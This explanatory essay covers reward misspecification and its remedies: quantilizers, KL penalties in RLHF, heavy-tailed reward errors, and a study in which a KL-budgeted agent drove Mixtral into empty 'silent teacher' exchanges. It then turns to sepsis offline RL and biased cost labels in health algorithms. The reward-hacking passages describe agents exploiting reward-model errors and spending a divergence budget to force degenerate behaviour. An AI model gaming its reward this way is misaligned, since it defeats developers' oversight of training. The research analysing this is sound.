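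When a harmful practice is common, it breaks the assumption that k is small, even if k doesn't look large. In CAST, the two drugs raised the death rate by 4.7 percentage points. Suppose doctors gave them to 30% of eligible patients, and each extra death counts as a loss of 1. Then k is 0.3 × 0.047, or about 0.014. For q = 0.1, the bound on the loss, k/q, is about 0.14, which is three times the loss of 0.047 from giving the drugs to every patient.

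Carey's reasoning also depends on the demonstrations making up for what the stated reward leaves out. They can do this for harms that teachers know about and habitually avoid, which covers much of ordinary competence, but not for harms that teachers haven't noticed. Someone who doesn't know that a drug kills patients will neither include the deaths in the reward nor avoid the drug in the demonstrations.

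Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human plays for each. In one, a hopping robot had to travel far without falling, but its explicit reward was how far it leaned forward. In another, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. In the third, a pinball game, the player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as forbidden.

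In all three games, agents that simply maximized the explicit reward got a lot of it but performed badly on the true task, and quantilizers outperformed them. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Pinball. The experiments therefore support quantilizers as a defense against extreme optimization, but they don't show that quantilizers reliably improve on the people they learn from.

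### KL penalties and what they multiply

Developers of language models usually limit divergence in another way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgments of which answers are better, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a language model that maximizes this score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, so developers typically subtract a penalty based on KL divergence:

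maximize expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the base policy (often the same model before this stage of training), and β sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. If π always takes an action that has probability p under π₀, the KL divergence is log(1/p) nats, which is 0.7 nats when p is one half and 13.8 nats when p is one in a million.

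The best policy under this objective has the same form as Lim and colleagues' exp(Q/λ) rule, with the reward in place of the estimated value. At the optimum, moving a little probability from action b to action a must not change the total. The change in reward is r(a) − r(b), and the change in penalty is β times the difference between log(π(a)/π₀(a)) and log(π(b)/π₀(b)). Setting the two equal for every pair of actions gives:

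π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

The formula multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose a harmful action has a base probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1, all other actions have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The harmful action's weight is 0.3 × e², or about 2.22, and the other actions' combined weight is 0.7. The harmful action's new probability is 2.22/2.92, or about 0.76. The divergence is only about 0.45 nats, so the penalty is about 0.22, while the expected reward rises by 0.46.

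If the harmful action has a base probability of one in a million instead, the same formula gives it a final probability of only about seven in a million. Raising it to 0.76 would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats and a penalty of 5, far more than the reward could offset. The table gives the harmful action's final probability for several penalty strengths, with the same rewards.

| β | Base probability 30% | Base probability one in a million |
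|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 0.0002% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

With a moderate penalty, the rare action stays rare and the common one takes over. A stronger penalty brings the common action closer to 30% but never below it. *Advantage Matching* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to limit over-optimization of the reward while preserving the base policy's "desirable distributional characteristics", but the penalty also preserves undesirable ones. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base policy. This helps keep a variety of correct answers. But if the reward model can't distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one, the harmful answer also keeps its share relative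 to the harmless one.

A correct reward does not remove the problem entirely. If the harmful action has a reward of 0 and the others have 1, with β still at 0.5, the harmful action's probability falls from 30% to about 5.5%. Without the penalty, the best policy would never take it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the general point that if the base policy gives bad outputs some probability, so does the optimal policy, and that reducing that probability further lowers the total score. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that during training with noisy rewards, the penalty similarly pulls the share of bad answers back toward the base policy's share. This prevents a collapse into entirely bad answers when the reward is misleading, but it also limits how far a good reward can reduce them.

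Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers don't always use an explicit KL penalty, but argue that a trained policy usually stays close to its base anyway, because training starts there and rarely continues to convergence. In that case, the formula only approximates what the model learns.

### Rare errors with enormous rewards

How well a KL penalty limits rare actions depends on the size of the rewards. At β = 0.5, a one-in-a-million action reaches even odds if its reward exceeds the others by about 7. A quantilizer caps how much each action's probability can increase, whatever the reward. A 0.1-quantilizer raises a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 100,000, and its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. Another policy with a divergence of 2.3 nats could take that action about 20% of the time, because limiting KL divergence limits an average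 over actions and still allows a large increase for a single rare one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly this can fail. It models the measured reward as the true utility plus an error. The outcome depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the value grows. Insurance losses and city sizes are often roughly heavy-tailed.

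If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve an average reward as high as you like with a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as you like. Suppose the chance that the measured reward contains an error above t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million times. A policy that behaves like the base policy 99% of the time and produces such an error the other 1% gains at least about 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. A policy that instead produces an error above a million once in 100,000 times achieves the same gain with a divergence of less than 0.0002 nats. The measured reward can therefore grow without limit while the true utility stays no higher than the base policy's.

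This strategy requires a much larger KL divergence when the error has a light tail. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), producing an error above 1,000 on 1% of occasions requires about 10 nats rather than 0.08. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

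They then examined two open reward models for language, mainly through their rewards for tens of thousands of token sequences. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. If 1% of outputs were the best sequence they found, the KL divergence would exceed 13 nats, and the average reward would rise by only about 0.026. So they did not find the catastrophic case in these models.

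Their theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on how it proceeds, and a bounded reward rules out the unlimited version of the result. But the reassuring result for light tails assumes that error and utility are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is often false. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect reward models works as well as it does.

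Another remedy is to make the reward model pessimistic instead of penalizing distance from the base policy. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model needed the KL penalty to avoid exploiting its errors. With a reward model fine-tuned to give cautious estimates, the policy did better without the penalty, even though it moved far from the base policy, so the distance itself was not harmful.

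### When the base distribution is a prediction of people

So far the base distribution has been trusted behavior itself, but in practice it is usually a model's prediction of that behavior, which can be wrong. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study what happens when a capable agent stays close to such a prediction.

A small KL divergence from a model of human behavior doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the behavior itself. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1% because its training data don't rule the action out. An agent that matches the model exactly will take the action 1% of the time. Its divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from human behavior is infinite because people never take that action.

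The main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave, gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, and updates the weights as it observes people. The theorem applies when an event happens for the first time in the imitator's history. Suppose the event, the agent's reward function, and a third quantity that depends on the target reward and the history so far all have short descriptions. Then there is a policy that gets almost the maximum reward from then on and has only a small total divergence from the imitator.

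The proof pairs each hypothesis about people with a slightly longer one, in which they behave the same way until the event occurs and then maximize the reward. Both make identical predictions before the event, so earlier data cannot favor either one. Only the length of the extra instructions lowers the second one's weight. If those instructions take 20 bits, the reward-maximizing hypotheses together keep at least about one millionth of the total weight. Switching to maximizing the reward then adds at most about 14 nats of KL divergence in total, while the agent continues to collect the extra reward for the rest of its life.

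More data from the same people helps very little. As the record grows, the simplest unprecedented event still to come becomes harder to describe, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

This theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, so the researchers also looked for the mechanism in a real language model. As the base policy, they used Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The agent earned more reward when another program rated those replies more positive. The researchers gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, because a fixed penalty per token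 proved hard to tune.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send an empty reply, which counted as neutral and scored 0.5 each time. The agent used most of its budget early to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added very little KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used nearly all its budget trying to force the same pattern, with only moderate success. In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

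With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can make certain any behavior that has a probability of at least one in 22,026 under the model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but further than that from the people whose text the model had learned from. When conversations were twice as long and the total budget was the same, the 10-nat agent sent empty messages about as often, and the 20-nat agent sent them more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

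The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can redirect a predictive model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It doesn't show that the highest-reward behavior is simple in general, which the theorem also requires, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator. The harm was mild, since a silent teacher is only unhelpful and perhaps condescending.

### A cautious imitator

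Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose the set contains only two hypotheses, one giving actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other giving them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The imitator then assigns 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0 to C. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a human what to do.

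If the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. An agent that stays within a given KL budget of the imitator therefore also stays within that budget of the demonstrator, so it can never do something the demonstrator would never do. By choosing how many hypotheses to keep, the designer can make it as likely as desired that the true one is in the set throughout. The probability that the imitator asks for help also eventually falls to zero.

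Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a system like a modern language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step toward it, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, because all the models might miss the same plausible hypothesis. The constraint could also keep an agent from finding very good strategies that no human would use.

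### Predicting the demonstrators and judging them

A base distribution can fail because the model misjudges what trusted people would do, or because what those people do is unacceptable. The pessimistic imitator addresses the first problem. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that it addresses the second, since they assume only that the demonstrators can be trusted to avoid "particular bad outcomes". This assumption is sensible for outcomes the demonstrators are not going to cause, such as seizing control of the agent's own reward, but not for harms they regularly cause.

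Suppose doctors prescribe the heart drugs encainide or flecainide in 30% of their decisions, and after thousands of records the plausible hypotheses put the figure between 29% and 31%. The pessimistic imitator gives the drugs a probability of 29% and everything else 69%, and it asks for help the remaining 2% of the time. An agent with β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for suppressing premature beats would then raise the drugs' share to about 75%, almost the same as with a perfect copy of the doctors. More records would reduce the requests for help still further, because the imitator asks when it is uncertain about what doctors do, and it is least uncertain about common practice.

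A KL budget has the same limitation. Raising the probability of a practice from 30% to 100% uses 1.2 nats, so even the 10-nat budget in the teacher experiment would easily allow it once. If the agent makes many separate decisions and the doctors' choices are independent, it uses 1.2 nats each time, and a fixed total budget eventually runs out. But if 30% of doctors prescribe the drugs to all their patients, the imitator can recognize such a doctor from the first few prescriptions and predict that the rest will be the same. The agent then uses roughly 1.2 nats in total, mostly in the first few decisions, just as the silent teacher used most of its KL budget at the start.

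Asking a human would not necessarily help either, since many cardiologists in 1988 approved of the drugs.

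## Sepsis treatment: a model that learned to reduce support as patients worsened

The cardiologists who prescribed encainide and flecainide were wrong about what helped their patients. But even when doctors are right, their records can mislead a model if they leave out the reasons for the doctors' decisions. In intensive care, doctors often withdraw treatment from dying patients, and a log may show only that the dose fell as the patient got worse. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) trained a model to imitate such records and found that it recommended less treatment as a major warning sign increased.

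### Learning doses from intensive-care records

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs don't get enough oxygen. Doctors first give fluids into a vein and, if those aren't enough, add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The traditional target is a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg. A patient has septic shock if, despite enough fluids, they need vasopressors to reach the target and have a blood level above 2 mmol/L of lactate, a substance that can build up when tissues are short of oxygen. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors.

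In 2018, a team led from Imperial College London introduced the AI Clinician, which learned this balance by offline reinforcement learning. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it used data on 17,083 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions in Boston. The developers split each patient's record into four-hour blocks and sorted these into 750 patient states. They divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, which made 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if a patient survived and −100 if the patient died. From the records, the program estimated how each action changed a patient's state, and then chose the action with the highest expected reward. To guard against out-of-distribution (OOD) recommendations, the developers dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times,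 so the AI Clinician could recommend only treatments that doctors had given fairly often.

The developers estimated that the AI Clinician's policy was worth 84.5 on this reward scale, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. But Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that in most of the developers' 500 models, giving no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They attributed this partly to importance sampling, which the developers used to estimate a policy's value from old records. This method gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends.

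Suppose 60 of 100 patients are mildly ill and get no drugs, and 57 of them survive. The other 40 are severely ill and all get drugs, and 20 of them survive. The doctors' survival rate is 77%. A policy of never giving drugs agrees with the doctors only about the 60 mild cases. Its survival rate is estimated from those cases alone, so the estimate is 95% and leaves out all the patients the policy would harm.

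Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using 5,366 patients who had all received fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, the rebuilt version recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. One patient in a reconstruction is weak evidence about the original system, which recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them (30% of the time compared with 17% in a second database). But the problem with the evaluation method doesn't depend on that patient.

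### Why doses fall as lactate rises

When treatment can no longer save a patient, or the patient would not want it, doctors may move the patient to comfort care, where they focus on relieving symptoms and withdraw life support, including vasopressors. Ren and Liao cite a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths that involved withdrawal ranged from 0% to 84%. Lactate is often very high in these patients, so the records contain many cases of high lactate alongside a falling vasopressor dose.

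Suppose 100 patients have the same high lactate and are all on 10 units of a vasopressor. Sixty continue with full treatment, and doctors raise their dose to 14. The other 40 move to comfort care, and doctors stop the drug. The average dose falls 16%, to 8.4. A model that minimizes squared error and can't tell the two groups apart will learn to predict 8.4, which no patient received. That dose is too low for the first group, and the second group should get none.

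Ren and Liao call comfort care the "palliative confounder" because it is a hidden cause of the doses in the records. They call the resulting behavior "toxic mimicry". In this example, the doctors may have made the right decision for all 100 patients. Judged by the patient's own wishes, stopping the drug is acceptable if the patient wants only comfort and unacceptable if the patient wants to be kept alive. The measurements are the same in both cases, as in the two-worlds argument, and the data had no label for the patient's goals. MIMIC-III includes clinicians' notes, which may mention such decisions, but the two models were given only vital signs, laboratory results and demographics.

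Pessimism can't solve this problem, because withdrawing support is well represented in the data. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses Conservative Q-learning to recommend steroid treatment, and acknowledges that the method cannot remove bias caused by how doctors chose which patients to treat.

Adding outcomes changes the error but does not remove it. Patients usually die soon after withdrawal, so a learner trained on outcomes may treat the lower dose as the cause of death. Other rewards can push the learner toward lower doses. OVISS, a study of when to start the drug vasopressin, found that starting earlier was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital, as CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* reported. *ABC’S of AI* points out that the study's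 reward gave one point for each reduction in the dose of norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, and subtracted 20 for a death. Ignoring discounting, 20 reductions would cancel out a death. Under this reward, gradually withdrawing norepinephrine from a dying patient earns points.

### Two models and three audits

Ren and Liao compared two models trained on MIMIC-III. Each takes up to 24 hours of a patient's measurements in four-hour steps and recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors.

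The Medical Decision Transformer (MedDT) imitates doctors by learning to predict their next doses with as little squared error as possible. Its inputs also include the doctors' previous doses and the total reward still to come. The Historical Causal Transformer (HCT-RL) isn't given previous doses, because Ren and Liao suspected that a model given them would copy them instead of responding to the patient's condition. HCT-RL combines imitation with Conservative Q-learning, and gives less weight to common decisions when learning how valuable each dose is. It also learns to predict the patient's next measurements.

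MedDT did better than HCT-RL on the standard tests. Its prediction error on new patients was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742. Its estimated value was also slightly higher under fitted Q-evaluation, which uses the log to predict how much reward a policy would earn.

For the audits, Ren and Liao changed some of the test patients' measurements and recorded how the recommended doses changed. One audit added random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, on the assumption that this shouldn't affect the doses much. Another audit set lactate to 15 levels, from two standard deviations below the mean to five above, and left everything else as it was. The last audit lowered blood pressure, first alone and then while also raising heart rate and lactate. A good model should increase the vasopressor dose more steeply in the second case, because the patient is in more danger.

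| Test on MIMIC-III | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Estimated value | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Change in doses after noise in creatinine | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Treatment as lactate rises | Falls about 15%, then partly recovers | Rises about 10% |
| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Steeper vasopressor response when heart rate and lactate also worsen | Almost none | Yes |

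A rank correlation of +1.00 means treatment rose at every step up in lactate. It doesn't measure the size of the rise, which was only about 10% over the whole range.

Ren and Liao then ran two of the audits on MIMIC-IV, a newer database, without retraining the models. When heart rate and lactate worsened along with blood pressure, MedDT now recommended lower vasopressor doses than when blood pressure fell alone, while HCT-RL still recommended higher ones. They did not report the lactate audit there. Both databases come from the same hospital, so this is a limited check on whether the result holds elsewhere.

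### What caused the difference?

The lactate audit combined fluid and vasopressor doses into one measure, √(fluids² + vasopressors²), which can fall even when the vasopressor dose rises. For example, cutting fluids from 3 to 2.5 and raising vasopressors from 1 to 1.2 lowers it by about 12%. Some doctors favor using less fluid and more vasopressor, and the AI Clinician recommended this on average. So the 15% fall doesn't establish that MedDT reduced vasopressors as lactate rose. The blood-pressure audit on MIMIC-IV is better evidence about vasopressors because it measured them separately.

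Ren and Liao trained each model five times from different random starting points, but for the lactate and blood-pressure audits they used only each model's run with the lowest prediction error. They acknowledge that these results may vary between runs, as the creatinine audit's results did. In the creatinine run they illustrate, MedDT's sensitivity to noise rose from 0.058 on MIMIC-III to 0.10 on MIMIC-IV, and they interpret this as a sign that MedDT becomes more hazardous on new data. But averaged over all five runs, the sensitivity barely changed, from 0.060 to 0.062.

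Ren and Liao also didn't show that comfort care caused MedDT's behavior. They could have tested this by removing patients who moved to comfort care, retraining the model and checking whether the fall in treatment disappeared. The AI Clinician's developers had tried to exclude such patients for this reason. They removed anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them when the data period ended and died within 24 hours of that point. Ren and Liao write that they followed the AI Clinician's data pipeline, but don't mention this step. If they included it, they had already removed many of the withdrawals that they blame for the result.

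The reason for HCT-RL's better audit results is just as uncertain, because it differs from MedDT in several ways and Ren and Liao didn't test the components one at a time. They emphasize that the previous doses are hidden from the model. But HCT-RL still learns partly by imitating the doctors, including those who withdrew treatment. A steadily falling dose may even be the best available clue that a patient has moved to comfort care, and HCT-RL doesn't receive that information.

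A less prominent component could explain much of the difference. In HCT-RL's imitation training, an error on a nonzero dose counts 21 times as much as an error on a dose of zero. This gives little weight to complete withdrawals, but also to patients who never needed the drug. In the records that *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* analyzed, doctors gave no vasopressors about 85% of the time. Suppose doctors give 15% of similar patients a dose of 1 and give the rest nothing. Ordinary imitation then predicts an average dose of 0.15. With the extra weight, the prediction is (21 × 0.15)/(21 × 0.15 + 0.85), or about 0.79. HCT-RL's other training goals also affect its doses, but a model with this weighting will tend to give more treatment whether or not the patient needs it.

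When HCT-RL learns the value of doses, it also weights each decision by the inverse of its estimated probability, within limits. Ren and Liao argue that this reduces the influence of common withdrawals, but it does so only if withdrawals are the more common decision. Suppose that at high lactate, doctors raise the dose in 70% of cases and withdraw treatment in 30%. The weights are then 1/0.7 and 1/0.3, so each kind of decision gets half of the total weight, and the influence of withdrawals rises from 30% to 50%. This weighting is a frequency rule, as is the resampling of rare treatments that Nambiar and colleagues used. Such rules can correct for how common a treatment is, but they don't use any information about why doctors chose it.

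These weaknesses mostly affect Ren and Liao's explanation and their case for HCT-RL. Their point about evaluation needs only one example of a model that predicts doctors' doses accurately but responds wrongly to danger, and MedDT appears to be one.

### Adding clinical rules

The audits caught this behavior because Ren and Liao used a standard from outside the records, the guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group of doctors. But they had to interpret those guidelines. In their summary, doctors should use lactate to guide treatment and adjust vasopressors to reach targets such as blood pressure. The lactate audit turns this into a rule that total treatment should rise with lactate even when blood pressure stays the same. That rule is a reasonable test, but it is stricter than the advice it is based on.

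Other researchers build rules into the learner. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, combine an OOD defense with safety constraints, like the two limits on the warehouse robot. A classifier called the guardian draws a tight boundary around the patient states and treatments in the records. The learned policy must stay inside this boundary with high probability throughout a course of treatment, not just at the next decision. The safety constraints come from medical knowledge about dangerous physiological states, since the records may contain unsafe treatments.

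Yan and colleagues also write that staying within the data "implicitly aligns the learned strategies with accepted medical practices". It does align them with common practice, but common practice includes withdrawing support. The guardian would therefore allow a policy to stop vasopressors for a patient who wants full treatment, as long as the records contain enough similar cases. A penalty for low blood pressure could prevent this.

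In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) based four constraints on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines and penalized violations during training. On a benchmark built from MIMIC-III, the learned policy had the lowest violation rate of the methods they compared, but that rate was still 22.88%. They then added a filter that checks each recommended treatment against the guidelines before the system carries it out, which reduced the rate to 0.41%.

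The filter intervened often, changing about 21% of the policy's decisions. The low violation rate shows that the filter enforces its rules, but not that the rules help patients. A large group of experts produced the guidelines, but according to the paper's list of contributions, one researcher, Mi, turned them into clinical constraints that a program could check.

Such rules also can't use information the system doesn't have. If a rule requires vasopressors whenever blood pressure is too low, a filter will also apply it to a patient in comfort care and recommend treatment the patient has declined. The MedDT model erred in the opposite direction, but it too lacked information about the patient's goals of care. A hospital could record these goals and let the rules depend on them, which would address the problem more directly than a better estimate of how often doctors stop treatment.

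Guidelines can also be wrong or out of date, just as doctors were wrong to endorse the CAST drugs. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes growing evidence that a single blood-pressure target doesn't suit every patient with sepsis. A system with a strict filter would keep enforcing such a target until somebody changed the rule. Ren and Liao therefore treat their audits as a minimum requirement and say a model that passes them still needs testing on patients.

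### Errors from four-hour blocks

All these methods assume that the log shows what doctors did and when. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that nearly all sepsis studies had adopted the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks. Vasopressors work almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure could collapse and then recover after a doctor gives them, all within one block, as Jeter and colleagues describe. The summary of that block might then show a normal average pressure and a dose of vasopressors.

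This directly undermines OOD defenses. If many blocks look like this, a frequency check will classify giving vasopressors at normal blood pressure as familiar practice, even if no doctor ever did it. The processed log's support then includes combinations of situation and action that never occurred.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured a related error in the records of patients on insulin infusions. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises sharply at 1:00 p.m. and a nurse increases the insulin at 1:14. Researchers often divide such records into blocks of time and match each action with the measurements from the previous block, to avoid using measurements taken after a decision. If blocks start at 8:00 a.m. and noon, the nurse appears to have responded to the morning's blood sugar, and the rise appears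 to follow the extra insulin. Dividing the records into blocks reversed cause and effect for more than 70% of such pairs of measurements and actions.

To find out how much this matters, Frost and colleagues trained three algorithms on data from a simulator of type 1 diabetes and tested them in it. When the training data was grouped into four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation didn't reveal the problem. It was fairly accurate on the original data, but on the grouped data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved.

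The results may not carry over fully to sepsis, because they come from a simulation of insulin treatment in which the time between decisions was random and didn't depend on the patient's condition. But Ren and Liao used fitted Q-evaluation on four-hour sepsis data, so the difference of less than two points between their models is not a reliable basis for ranking them.

Shorter blocks sometimes help. Sun and Tang compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients, using an algorithm that excludes treatments doctors rarely gave. One- and two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable results overall when the algorithm used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behavior, but the pattern changed when the algorithm learned that estimate during training. These results also come from old records, evaluated with a form of importance sampling, which Jeter and colleagues had criticized.

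Few studies have checked such estimates against real patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Only three had tested their models in a prospective human trial, and 45 relied entirely on historical data. Yan and colleagues' estimate that their policy would reduce sepsis mortality by 78% compared with doctors' decisions also comes from historical data, so it does not yet show that patients would live longer.

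## Health spending as a measure of medical need

Developers trained a widely used algorithm to predict how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals used the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost.

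Hospitals used the scores to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals try to reserve them for the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

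The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Each year the algorithm calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

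### More illness at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was supposed to predict. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure that was 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, that was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier studies, the researchers calculated that these gaps correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for HbA1c.

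They then simulated a selection without this disparity. They swapped White patients above the cutoff with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the program rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure measures the size of the disparity, but a corrected algorithm would not necessarily reach it. The simulation used illnesses recorded after the algorithm had made its prediction, and it replaced White patients only with Black patients, never with sicker White patients.

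Black patients were sicker on average than White patients, with 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2. A comparison of selection rates that ignored this difference might have suggested that the algorithm favored Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

Spending depends on the care a patient receives as well as on how ill the patient is. Black patients in the study cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540), because they were sicker. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

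The researchers suggest several reasons. Even with insurance, poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to take time off work. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or lower trust in doctors. In a randomized trial they cite, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

The algorithm learned this spending pattern correctly. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A test of how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would therefore have found little wrong. This was the usual kind of test, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms this way, including this one. More accurate predictions would not have helped, since, as the researchers wrote, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially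 biased on health".

An OOD check would probably not have flagged these patients, because their data were ordinary insurance claims. Receiving too little care for one's illness was also part of the usual pattern, so it would not have made a patient look unusual.

Suppose a program has two places and three candidates. Patients A and B each have five active chronic conditions. A sees specialists regularly, while B has trouble getting time off work and often goes without care. Patient C has four conditions. Assume that each patient's care will cost the same next year as it did last year, and that the algorithm predicts this perfectly.

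| Patient | Active chronic conditions | Yearly cost | Rank by predicted cost | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $14,000 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| B | 5 | $9,000 | 3 | 1 (tied) |
| C | 4 | $11,000 | 2 | 3 |

The program admits A and C if it ranks by predicted cost, but A and B if it ranks by illness. The cost predictions are already correct, so more data or a better model would not get B into the program.

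### Changing the target

A model's label is the quantity it learns to predict, and label bias is a systematic difference between the label and the quantity that matters. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether changing the label would reduce the disparity. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. For each model, the table shows how much of the year's costs and illness the top 3% of patients accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

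| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new model predicted spending less well, as the patients it selected accounted for about a quarter less of total costs than those the old model selected. But they accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions and almost the same share of avoidable costs. Whether the new model is less accurate therefore depends on what the hospital wants to predict.

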